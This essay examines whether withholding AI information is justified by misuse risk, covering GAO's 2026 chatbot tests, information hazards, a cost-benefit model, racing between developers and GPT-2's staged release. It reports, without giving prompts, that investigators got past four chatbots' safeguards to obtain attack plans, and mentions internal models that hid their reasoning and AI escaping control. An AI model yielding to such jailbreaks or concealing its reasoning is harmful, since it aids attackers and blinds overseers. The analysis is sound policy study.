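# Secrecy about AI development and the argument from misuse by outsiders

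## What is kept secret, from whom, and on what ground

AI companies and governments withhold much of what they know about AI development. One reason they give is that criminals, hostile states or reckless rivals could use it to do harm. The same worry arose earlier in biology and computer security. In AI, the argument covers very different material, from the numbers that make up a model to the wording of a question that gets past a chatbot's refusals. It may be sound for some of this material and weak for the rest.

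In the spring of 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, tested the four most used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) without the companies' knowledge. Its investigators checked whether the chatbots would help someone plan an attack on a crowd or on the electricity grid. All four did, each in under 12 hours, after the investigators bypassed the safeguards using techniques that GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as common.

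GAO released its report to the public on 18 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The findings identify the chatbots only as Platforms A to D, GAO removed details from one table, and the report includes none of the prompts. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO feared disclosure could help others repeat the experiments. Kevin Walsh, one of the officials behind the report, also gave safety as the reason for leaving out the "recipes", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

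The risk of misuse clearly explains why the prompts were withheld, but it explains less well why the chatbot behind each plan was not named. A name might help an attacker decide where to start, but it would also interest customers and embarrass a company. GAO also had reason to be careful with names because it agreed with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that there were too few trials to compare platforms. GAO also did not measure the chatbots' uplift over an ordinary internet search. Uplift is how much a tool or a piece of information increases someone's ability to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. Anthropic raised this point, and IBTimes UK reports that GAO thought a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope.

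The omissions also kept useful detail from an AI developer. In a letter that Scripps News quoted in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

### The kinds of information

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". His dimensions included code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A laboratory can publish its papers but withhold its code, or discuss its safety methods but not its goals. Bostrom pointed out that even the most open laboratories of 2016 could have been more open, for instance by leaving webcams and microphones on so that outsiders could follow their management meetings. Describing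 the disputes of the 2020s requires a slightly different list.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. They are closer to a finished tool than to knowledge about one. A company that publishes them can no longer restrict who uses the model or watch what they do with it, but it can hold back some of the model's capability before release. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), and said that it had removed hacking-related data from the training material. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, nobody outside the company has verified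 the figures, and the trimmed model still beat its predecessor.

Code and training methods for a large model are of little use to someone without the computers to run them, so they matter more to a rival company or a state than to a lone criminal. They are also hard to separate into safe and dangerous parts. Bostrom observed that basic AI research seeks general solutions, so the same algorithm has a very wide range of uses. An author can leave the code for an autonomous weapon out of a publication, but it is much harder to publish a better learning algorithm in a form that excludes military uses.

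Measured capabilities are test results showing what a model can do, how reliably and how fast. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer applies to those capabilities, and their weaknesses are the ways past them. GAO published its finding that the chatbots could supply usable attack plans, but withheld the ways past the safeguards that would let someone obtain those plans.

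Incidents are cases in which something has already gone wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic published the cases because, it wrote, it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It did not name the research institutes or the countries in its biological cases. The ground it gave, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt* (2026), was uncertainty about what the researchers intended. That is a reason of fairness to people who may be innocent, and it would hold even if no hostile actor ever read the report. (A hostile actor, here and below, is a person, group or state that would use information to do harm on purpose.)

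Outsiders have particular trouble learning how companies use their unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has one section on its coverage of unreleased models and another on the scope of its redactions, the passages it removes before publication. Other information comes from leaks. In November 2026 the news site Axios drew on more than two dozen sources to describe internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI, including some that had concealed how they reached their answers. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it unless they steal it, but it also leaves the people who might be harmed by its failures unable to judge the danger.

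Plans and goals include what a company intends to build, when, and under what conditions it would stop. The last category is facts about who is building what and where, including the sites of data centres, the suppliers of chips, and the names and employers of key staff. Many of these facts are individually public, and journalists and researchers collect them, so the decision to publish often lies with people who have never worked for an AI developer.

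Bostrom judged openness about safety measures and goals plausibly good both for people now living and for later generations. Openness about code, science and possibly capabilities worried him because, even if nobody meant harm, it could make the race between developers so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that took extra time or reduced performance.

### The outsiders, and grounds other than misuse

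Developers want to keep information from several kinds of people, who lack different things. Financially motivated criminals appear throughout Anthropic's account of misuse, alongside suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware sellers and state propaganda institutions. A criminal who wants money will usually take whatever is cheap and works. GAO's two scenarios were about terrorists, and the agency was concerned that chatbots fill gaps in knowledge for people with little skill. A hostile state, by contrast, may already have skilled staff, computers and an intelligence service. It would gain less from a prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusals than from a set of weights or a training method, and it has more ways of getting those than criminals or terrorists do.

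Careless competitors are a different sort of outsider, who want to build the same systems and will skip precautions to do it faster. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes the "enemy hazard", where information strengthens someone who may attack, from the "competitiveness hazard", where it strengthens a rival and so weakens one's own position. The careless competitor fits neither description neatly. The public's concern is an accident with a powerful system, not the developer's loss of market share. Yet secrecy helps prevent both losses, and a company that wants to keep its lead can sincerely describe its rivals as reckless.

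Trade secrecy is therefore the ground that most needs to be distinguished from misuse. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, in *Контроль вместо безопасности*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what independent evaluators of their models publish. The report described a fear that commercial secrets would reach competitors. The measures under discussion included a ban on evaluators working for several rival laboratories at once. Such a ban makes sense as protection against competitors but not against misuse, since an evaluator who works for two companies is no more likely than any other to pass material to a terrorist. Scientists objected that the information companies regard as trade secrets is often what others need to know about the risks.

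In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) accepted that some restriction might be right, but they wanted established procedures for deciding on it, partly so that laboratories could not use misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. An outsider who sees only the finished decision can seldom tell whether it came from concern about misuse or from a wish to keep an advantage. One useful test is whom the holder is willing to tell, since someone worried only about misuse has no reason to refuse a trustworthy auditor who can keep the material safe.

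### Forms of withholding

Whittlestone and Ovadya divided the choice of how to release research into content (what is released), timing (when) and distribution (to whom). Total secrecy means never releasing anything to outsiders, and in its strictest form it hides even the existence of the research. Researchers rarely go that far, but few always release a fully working system with the data, code and models needed for straightforward replication. Their reasons for withholding material are usually practical or commercial.

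In computer security, people who find a flaw commonly delay publishing the details while others build a defence. Delay is most useful when there is something to repair in the meantime. If a scientific result has no corresponding defence, delay only postpones when other people get it, though this may still help if they would otherwise use it before anyone was ready.

Redaction removes or alters part of a document and leaves the rest open. Confidential reporting sends the fuller version to an authority or another body with a duty to act on it. Anthropic did something similar with its misuse cases when it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where it thought this appropriate, and published only selected cases. Vetted access goes to people whom the holder has checked and who have accepted conditions, such as not passing the material on. If GAO gave Anthropic the detail it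 requested on such terms, the prompts would reach engineers who could act on them but stay out of the public report.

A single document can mix these forms. In the GAO case, OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and had mostly obtained more refusals and safer answers. The company could therefore work with exchanges that the public cannot read, and because GAO did not verify the improvement, the public has to take OpenAI's word for it.

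### Information hazards

The general term for the danger in all these cases is "information hazard," from Bostrom's 2011 paper. It means a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom set aside false information, though it can also do damage. This restriction matters for chatbots, which produce a mix of true and false information. One of the attack plans that GAO obtained relied on a date when no event was taking place, and other responses contained inaccurate maps.

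Bostrom sorted information hazards in several ways. The sorting that matters most for AI goes by the form in which the information travels.

- A data hazard lies in specific detail. His example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the detail. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a well-prepared developer needs, who can work out the rest.
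- An attention hazard lies in pointing at something already known. If a country's public debate dwells on its defences against viral attack, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a promising weapon.

Drawing attention to information can be dangerous even when the information is already public, because a hostile actor has countless ways of doing harm to choose from, and anyone who narrows the search helps him. This risk, called an attention hazard, answers the common objection that there is no point in keeping public information quiet. But the reasoning has no obvious stopping point. Taken alone, it would count against most public discussion of danger, since a warning about a weakness draws attention to the weakness, and so does a law against exploiting it.

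Of these types, the prompts and plan details that GAO withheld are data. Its published finding that common techniques defeat the safeguards of all four leading chatbots is an idea, and its choice of the electricity grid as a test scenario draws some attention to the grid. GAO evidently thought that Congress needed to know that much to act on the problem.

Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the hidden information is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. He did not offer his typology of information hazards as a case for secrecy, and classifying something as a hazard does not by itself justify withholding it. He declined to estimate how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits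 of information, and said that one would have to settle those questions before drawing conclusions about policy.

### How the argument entered AI

When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it presented itself as a laboratory that would spread AI as widely as possible, but its founders had reservations from the start. In an email of 20 November 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

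The fuller argument came on 2 January 2016. A correspondent whose name remains blacked out had written to Elon Musk, another founder, that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger to the world, and had pointed him to a blog post. Musk forwarded the message, and Ilya Sutskever, also a founder, replied within the hour. The post described a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes vastly more capable in a very short time. Sutskever argued that if this happened, and if a safe AI were harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware" to build the unsafe kind. He wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI, and that everyone should benefit from AI but it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

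The outsider in this email is a rich, careless competitor. Sutskever did not mention criminals or terrorists, and his argument depends on both of his suppositions. He also gave recruitment as a reason for staying open in the meantime. Bostrom described the same incentive that year: good researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so a laboratory that wants to hire them has reason to let them, whatever it thinks about the public good. A company with that incentive may become more secretive when the danger grows or when it no longer needs openness to attract staff, and both can happen at once.

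In March 2016 another founder, Greg Brockman, drafted an answer for a magazine's fact-checker. He wrote that in the long run it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He was suggesting delay, which is a milder position than Sutskever's. In the same message he also gave the opposing argument, that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they can keep any one bad actor in check.

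The public learned of Sutskever's email eight years later. Musk had sued OpenAI, alleging that it had become a closed-source subsidiary of Microsoft in all but name (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI (2024) replied by publishing old correspondence to show that he had agreed to less openness. In the text of its reply, it quoted only the part of the email between the sentence about the unscrupulous builder and the remark about recruitment. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another in private, but OpenAI chose that passage to support its side of the dispute.

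In its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This resembles Bostrom's division, with less openness about how to build powerful systems and more about how to make them safe. The charter gives no threshold at which publication should stop and no procedure for deciding.

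OpenAI acted on the expectation the following year, when it at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry behind that decision "misplaced" in retrospect. He now wants to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", and he also warns that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. The principles promise wide access to AI but do not commit OpenAI to publishing weights or research. This position is close to Sutskever's 2016 distinction between sharing the fruits of AI and sharing the science.

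## The argument premise by premise

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a 2018 statement of principles, contains a short version of the argument. Whittlestone and Ovadya quote its principle that restricting public access to an AI system is prudent when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is very likely. They also quote another of its principles, that AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Serious and likely misuse does not settle which principle should take priority, because secrecy might fail to prevent the misuse or might do more harm than it prevents. The argument needs six premises to reach the conclusion that someone should withhold a piece of information.

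1. Hostile actors exist who want the information.
2. The information would give them uplift.
3. Secrecy would keep it from them.
4. The harm that secrecy avoids is greater than what secrecy loses.
5. No milder measure would do as well.
6. The party withholding the information is a trustworthy judge of all this.

The claims about hostile actors, uplift and leaks are empirical, so evidence could in principle settle them, although some of that evidence is itself secret. The claim that hostile actors exist is the easiest to accept, though people may accept it too quickly. Anthropic's published cases show criminals and suspected state groups using AI, but the premise is about people who want the particular information being kept secret.

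Uplift depends on what the hostile actor could do anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, list several factors that determine how much a publication helps an attacker. The attacker has to come across the research and understand it, and may then need a lot of money, skill and further knowledge to use it. The attacker may also have counterfactual possession, meaning they would have gained the knowledge even without the publication, for instance by discovering it independently or getting it from other attackers.

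Even when information is dangerous, withholding it may not keep it from attackers. By leaving out its prompts, GAO may have denied them some convenient wording, but it can hardly have hidden techniques that were already common.

Whether the harm avoided outweighs what is lost depends on both facts and values. Researchers can study how much a secret slows science or weakens public oversight, but their findings cannot settle how much of either loss is worth accepting to prevent one attack. Shevlane and Dafoe considered only security, setting aside benefits of publication such as economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control of science. They therefore warned that publication could be right even when it helped attackers more than defenders. Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that disagreement among AI researchers came partly from values but mostly from differing beliefs about the risks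 on each side, how well restriction works, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive.

The premise about milder measures is easy to overlook if secrecy is compared only with full publication. Besides delay, redaction and vetted access, researchers can put extra work into defensive tools and publish those. Whittlestone and Ovadya also suggested assessing the risk when a project begins, so that researchers could avoid some dangerous lines of work and have less to hide later. This premise is mostly empirical, but people who value openness differently will disagree about which measures count as mild.

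Trust in the holder depends partly on its competence and incentives, and its past decisions are some evidence of both. It also depends on authority, because a company could judge a danger correctly and still have no standing to decide what everyone else may know. In biology, as Whittlestone and Ovadya note, specialist organisations determine the risk level of different microorganisms, so a laboratory does not have to judge the risk of its own work. AI had no comparable arrangement when they wrote in 2019.

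How the argument changes depends on which premise is false. If the information wouldn't make hostile actors more capable of harm, or would reach them anyway, the risk of misuse is no reason to withhold it. If a milder measure would work as well, the holder should use it, though it may still keep the information from the public. If the holder is a poor judge, someone else should decide, and might still choose secrecy.

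### A simple model

Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) begins with a disagreement between open-source programmers, who tend to think that disclosure improves security, and military and intelligence experts, who tend to think that secrecy does. Swire, a legal scholar, proposed that each group could be right about its own circumstances, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. An army gains little by publishing the location of its land mines, because outsiders can teach it little about them, whereas a software project may gain a lot by publishing its code, because outsiders find and repair flaws.

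Swire arranged the two effects in a two-by-two table. Putting numbers on them, and adding the chance that secrecy fails, shows how several of the six premises depend on one another. The model needs five quantities:

- H is the harm if misuse succeeds.
- a is the rise in the probability of successful misuse if attackers get the information.
- d is the fall in that probability if defenders get it.
- s is the share of the attackers' gain that secrecy prevents. It is 1 if no attacker ever gets the information and 0 if they all get it anyway.
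- B is the value of the other benefits that secrecy loses, such as scientific progress and public oversight.

Publication raises the probability of successful misuse by a and lowers it by d. Under secrecy, attackers still obtain the part that leaks or that they rediscover, which raises the probability by (1 − s)·a, and defenders gain nothing. The difference between the two policies is s·a − d. Multiplying by H gives the expected harm that secrecy avoids, and secrecy pays if this is more than the other benefits lost:

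(s·a − d)·H > B

Suppose that H is 1,000 units of harm, a is 2% and d is 0.5%. These figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. If secrecy prevents nine tenths of the attackers' gain, it avoids (0.018 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 13 units of harm. If it prevents only a fifth, the result is (0.004 − 0.005) × 1,000 = −1. Secrecy then adds one unit of harm, because the attackers keep most of their gain and the defenders lose theirs. The last column of the table subtracts other benefits worth 5 units.

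| Share of attackers' gain prevented (s) | Harm avoided by secrecy | Net result when B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −5 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −6 |

With B at 5, secrecy breaks even when it prevents exactly half of the attackers' gain. In general, the break-even point is s = (d + B/H)/a. A larger H makes the other benefits small by comparison, but it cannot bring the break-even point below d/a, which is 0.25 here. People often defend secrecy by pointing to the size of the possible catastrophe, but a larger catastrophe strengthens the case against secrecy if secrecy prevents less than a quarter of the attackers' gain. If H were 100,000 and secrecy prevented only a fifth of that gain, withholding the information would add 100 units of harm.

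The result is also sensitive to uplift. If a is 1% instead of 2% and everything else stays the same, the break-even point rises from 0.5 to 1, so even perfect secrecy only breaks even.

The premise about milder measures also requires comparing complete secrecy with telling only defenders. Suppose the holder tells defenders in confidence and they get the full benefit, but leaks become more likely because more people know, so s falls from 0.9 to 0.8. Compared with publication, this policy avoids 0.8 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 16 units of harm, while complete secrecy avoids 13. In this example, complete secrecy is better than publication but worse than telling defenders in confidence.

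The model uses one value of s for everybody, although secrecy may stop a lone criminal almost completely and a foreign intelligence service hardly at all. It also leaves out timing. If defenders can repair a weakness within three months, a three-month delay might deny attackers most of their gain with little loss, while permanent secrecy would increase that loss without adding protection.

The model also treats s as fixed, but secrecy can affect its own chances of success, for instance by drawing attention to what is hidden. Writing about military technology in 2011, Bostrom suggested that leaks might become faster as the leader's advantage grows, in which case s would fall as there was more to hide.

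The numbers also depend on whether the decision concerns a single paper or the whole field. Researchers sometimes defend a publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that the paper adds only a little to what is already available. By that reasoning, a is tiny for almost any single paper, and if everyone in a field reasons this way, the field will publish everything. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that researchers should exclude such considerations and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for a body that sets common rules. It is harder to accept for one laboratory that has good reason to think the others will not follow, since it would give something up by holding back and prevent very little.

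Finally, nobody can measure these quantities with much precision. In the example, changing s from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the verdict, and few holders of a secret could tell those two values apart. The model is more useful for checking whether someone's stated reasons support their conclusion than for producing an answer.

### Trade secrets and public alarm

Protecting trade secrets is a separate reason for withholding information. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effect of disclosure on security and its effect on competition as two largely independent assessments. Both could favor withholding the training method of a very capable model, but they would still be separate arguments.

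Trade secrecy does have a public justification. Bostrom described a tradition in economics, going back to Joseph Schumpeter, which holds that a firm needs some temporary monopoly over its ideas to have a reason to pay for research. That reasoning would also support patents, which require the inventor to publish. A company worried only about competitors might accept this exchange, but a patent would not help a company worried about terrorists, who can read patents and have no reason to respect them.

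In the model, the decision can go wrong when the same company weighs both. The company counts its commercial gain from secrecy alongside the harm avoided, while much of B falls on other people, who may have no part in the decision. It can therefore sincerely believe the misuse argument and still choose secrecy in cases where the inequality does not hold.

Fear of public alarm is a different reason for secrecy, because the people kept in ignorance are the public. Bostrom observed that technocrats might worry that wide public engagement with advanced AI would produce "more heat than light". They might cite Europe's debates over genetically modified crops, where in their view public involvement obstructed useful technology. He contrasted this with the democratic view that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, chief executives or government insiders, who may have narrow interests.

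Alarm can even improve security. Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication helps defenders partly by alerting them to problems they had not noticed, so some of what an official calls alarm may be the reaction that gets a weakness repaired. An official who says a report would help terrorists, but really fears it would frighten voters, is using an argument about uplift to support a conclusion about who should take part in politics.

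### Openness and the race between developers

The argument from racing is closer to the misuse argument because it also supports secrecy and involves dangerous outsiders, but those outsiders need not intend harm. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) illustrates the difference with three invented characters. Dr. Evil wants to use AI for bad ends. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and will test for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral does not worry about control and wants to finish first.

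An interviewer asked OpenAI's founders whether sharing their work would empower Dr. Evil. Sam Altman answered that many AI systems in many hands would restrain the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought this missed the larger danger. He expected the first superhuman AI to be so hard to control that if anyone could use it at all, even a villain, the outcome would be better than he had reason to hope. He opposed openness because Dr. Amoral could download Dr. Good's results and switch the system on while Dr. Good was still testing. Publication would let "the most careless person in the world" set the pace. Alexander opposed publishing even though he considered misuse almost irrelevant, so the arguments from misuse and from carelessness can be accepted or rejected separately.

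Bostrom worked out the mechanism in a 2016 paper. Developers differ in their algorithms, computing power and data. If they all have the same algorithms, or even the same code, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front near the end of the race. This has two effects on what he called the control problem, which is how to make an AI system do what its designers intend.

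With too short a lead, the leading developer loses the option of pausing. Developers might be able to build some part of the control mechanism only once the rest of the system is nearly complete. Bostrom supposed that this work takes six months. A developer with a two-year lead could do it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would be overtaken by a less careful competitor.

The leader also loses the option of accepting a weaker system for the sake of safety. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer far ahead could accept that handicap for a while, perhaps until better methods of control removed it or until countries agreed to block the launch of the unsafe version. In a close race, a developer that chose the slower system could lose.

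The number of competitors matters too, because the whole field is only as careful as its least careful member. If each team independently had a 5% chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 14% with three teams and about 64% with twenty. A larger group would also find it harder to agree on restraint.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that their framework could extend to careless users, with negligence in place of hostility. They noted, however, that when the danger comes from a defect in the technology, researchers can repair it before or after publication. With a hostile user there may be nothing to repair, because the system is doing exactly what the user wants. A developer worried about carelessness can therefore take the milder measure of waiting and publishing a corrected version.

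The racing argument has weakened in one respect since 2015. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) that he and others had opposed OpenAI's plan to be open before they knew how much computing power and training would matter. They had imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a leading laboratory. He now thinks that people who download an open-weight model can use it but cannot improve on it. He put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones and thought that this lead would give some warning of danger. If he is right, openness about algorithms mainly tightens the race among the few organisations with enormous computing resources. That does little to answer the misuse argument, since a criminal can misuse a model without improving it.

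### What Bostrom would share

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it did not reveal too much else. Developers have fewer chances to get objective feedback on safety than on performance, so they can fool themselves about safety more easily, and outsiders are especially useful for correcting them. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making somebody else's product faster.

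Bostrom also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance, which should help projects whose aims appeal to many people and may build trust. If developers expect to share in the benefits even when a rival finishes first, they have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. He suggested that cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges of collaboration could strengthen that expectation.

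Bostrom thought the effect of openness about science and code depended on timing. If advanced AI was still far off, anything published now would have spread widely by the final stage anyway, so early openness might bring its benefits without making the race closer. A project could start open and close later, which is roughly what Ilya Sutskever proposed to his fellow founders in January 2016. But Bostrom pointed out that an openness policy a company can reverse is not a credible promise to share advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

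He was undecided about disclosing measured capabilities. Knowing what AI systems can do helps governments and the public prepare. But in a simple model he cited, developers who knew more about one another's capabilities took greater risks.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) revised that result. In the earlier model, the best performer always wins. In the new one, two states race to build a powerful technology, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The state with the higher performance is more likely to win, but chance also affects the outcome. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has invested in safety, the more likely a disaster that harms both states.

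Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. The calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, meaning a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. In other races, public knowledge of capabilities is therefore less dangerous than each state knowing only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues also recall Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The model is about states and rests on strong simplifications, so it is little help in estimating the size of the effect among companies, but it does undercut the assumption that hiding capabilities always slows a race.

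### Capture by a small group

Bostrom acknowledged that a close race also has an advantage, because it makes a single developer less likely to become powerful enough to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk had given this as a reason for founding OpenAI, saying that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

Bostrom thought the effect of openness depended on what was scarce. If computing power is the bottleneck, sharing algorithms moves influence towards people with wealth and political power, because they can buy or control computers. A small group would lose the advantage that a secret breakthrough could have given it. If the bottleneck is one last idea, openness could instead favour a small group.

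Bostrom illustrated this with a formula, applied here to percentages chosen for illustration. Suppose that building the AI takes k separate ideas, and that in the time available a large group has an 80% chance of finding each one, while a lone researcher has a 20% chance. If both work in secret, each must find every idea independently, so the large group is (0.8/0.2)^k times as likely to succeed, which is 1,024 times for five ideas. If everyone shares results and only the last idea is missing, the large group is only four times as likely to succeed. Sharing would then give very small groups a much better chance of building the AI than they would have under secrecy, including a chance to take control.

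He also doubted Altman's suggestion that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same published code might all share a flaw, and competition among them would not guarantee that any stayed under human control.

Bostrom judged that a closer race would do more harm than good if the main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He thought the case for a close race was more plausible for someone who gives priority to people now alive. Such a person might care much more about getting some share of an immensely rich future than about its size, and a close race makes it more likely that many people get a share. Readers with different priorities could therefore accept every factual claim in his paper and still disagree about openness.

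The misuse argument depends on the hostile actors being outsiders and on the developer having trustworthy judgment. But if the developer, or a government that takes it over, might use advanced AI against everyone else, secrecy protects a possible hostile actor from the people who could have resisted it.

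## How much the information would help someone who means harm

In the example above, halving the attackers' gain from publication meant that even perfect secrecy only broke even. That gain depends on who would read the information as well as what it contains. Instructions for training a large model are useless to someone who cannot follow them, and they add little for someone who already has a better method.

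### Knowledge an attacker can use but not discover

Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, and whether they could do anything with it.

The chance that attackers will discover the information themselves varies between fields. In some, only people who would never misuse the necessary skill and equipment have them, while in others the attackers are among the best in the world. If attackers readily share what they find, one competent group's discovery can help many others that could never have made it. Shevlane and Dafoe count what attackers would find for themselves, but not what other researchers would publish.

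Whether attackers notice and understand a publication depends partly on how and where researchers present it. Publications also differ in how much an attacker would have to add to them to do harm, a factor that Shevlane and Dafoe call sufficiency. In the extreme case, the publication contains everything the attacker needs.

Some defensive knowledge can also help attackers. For instance, a program that recognises machine-written text can help someone produce text that it fails to recognise. OpenAI published such a program in November 2019 to help researchers, and acknowledged that adversaries could use it to evade detection.

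Whittlestone and Ovadya also consider the return on effort. Adversaries who know about a capability and have the skill to use it may still choose not to if an easier method works as well.

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. How far this zone extends depends on the information. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, publishing it helps even very capable actors. If the publication is a finished program that exploits a software flaw, people with almost no expertise can use it too.

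People who favour publication sometimes point to a state that could do the research itself. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, most of whom have less talent and computing power than a state. By the same reasoning, people who favour secrecy should not assume that the information would help every wrongdoer.

### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 is the best-known attempt to act on this kind of reasoning in AI. The model, announced on 14 February 2019, had been trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam.

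The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. OpenAI withheld those weights, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It also said it was not sure the decision was right.

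OpenAI then released larger versions in stages (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, it gave selected research groups access to the unreleased versions under a legal agreement. One group, at Cornell University, asked people how credible they found text from three of the models.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
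|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Their suspicion was understandable, since OpenAI had demonstrated the withheld model to a few news outlets. The digital rights group EFF took no position on whether withholding the model was correct, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

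By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The developers of Grover, a similar model built to generate fake news for research, also withheld their largest version for a time.

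Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had no previous experience with language models. Working with colleagues, they replicated OpenAI's largest model and published the weights before OpenAI released its own. In *OpenGPT-2*, they estimated that the computing they used was worth about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that replication was not difficult.

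The replication is good evidence that OpenAI could not keep GPT-2 from a competent team for long, but weaker evidence that it could not keep the model from spammers. Google gave the students their computing, which a criminal would probably have had to pay for. The students also relied partly on earlier publication, since they adapted code from the Grover project and used a component that OpenAI had released with its small models. A criminal could have downloaded the same code.

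The students also rebuilt the withheld dataset from the paper's description and published it as OpenWebText. Four years later, people were downloading it close to 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

Gokaslan and colleagues said one reason they published was that others could do the same. OpenAI had already listed likely replication by others among its reasons for the May release, and in November it observed that motivated actors could replicate such models without its help. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to exclude this reasoning, in which each side cites what others would do. But the field had kept a full-sized model from the public for at least six months, so publication was not inevitable from the start.

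#### The search for misuse

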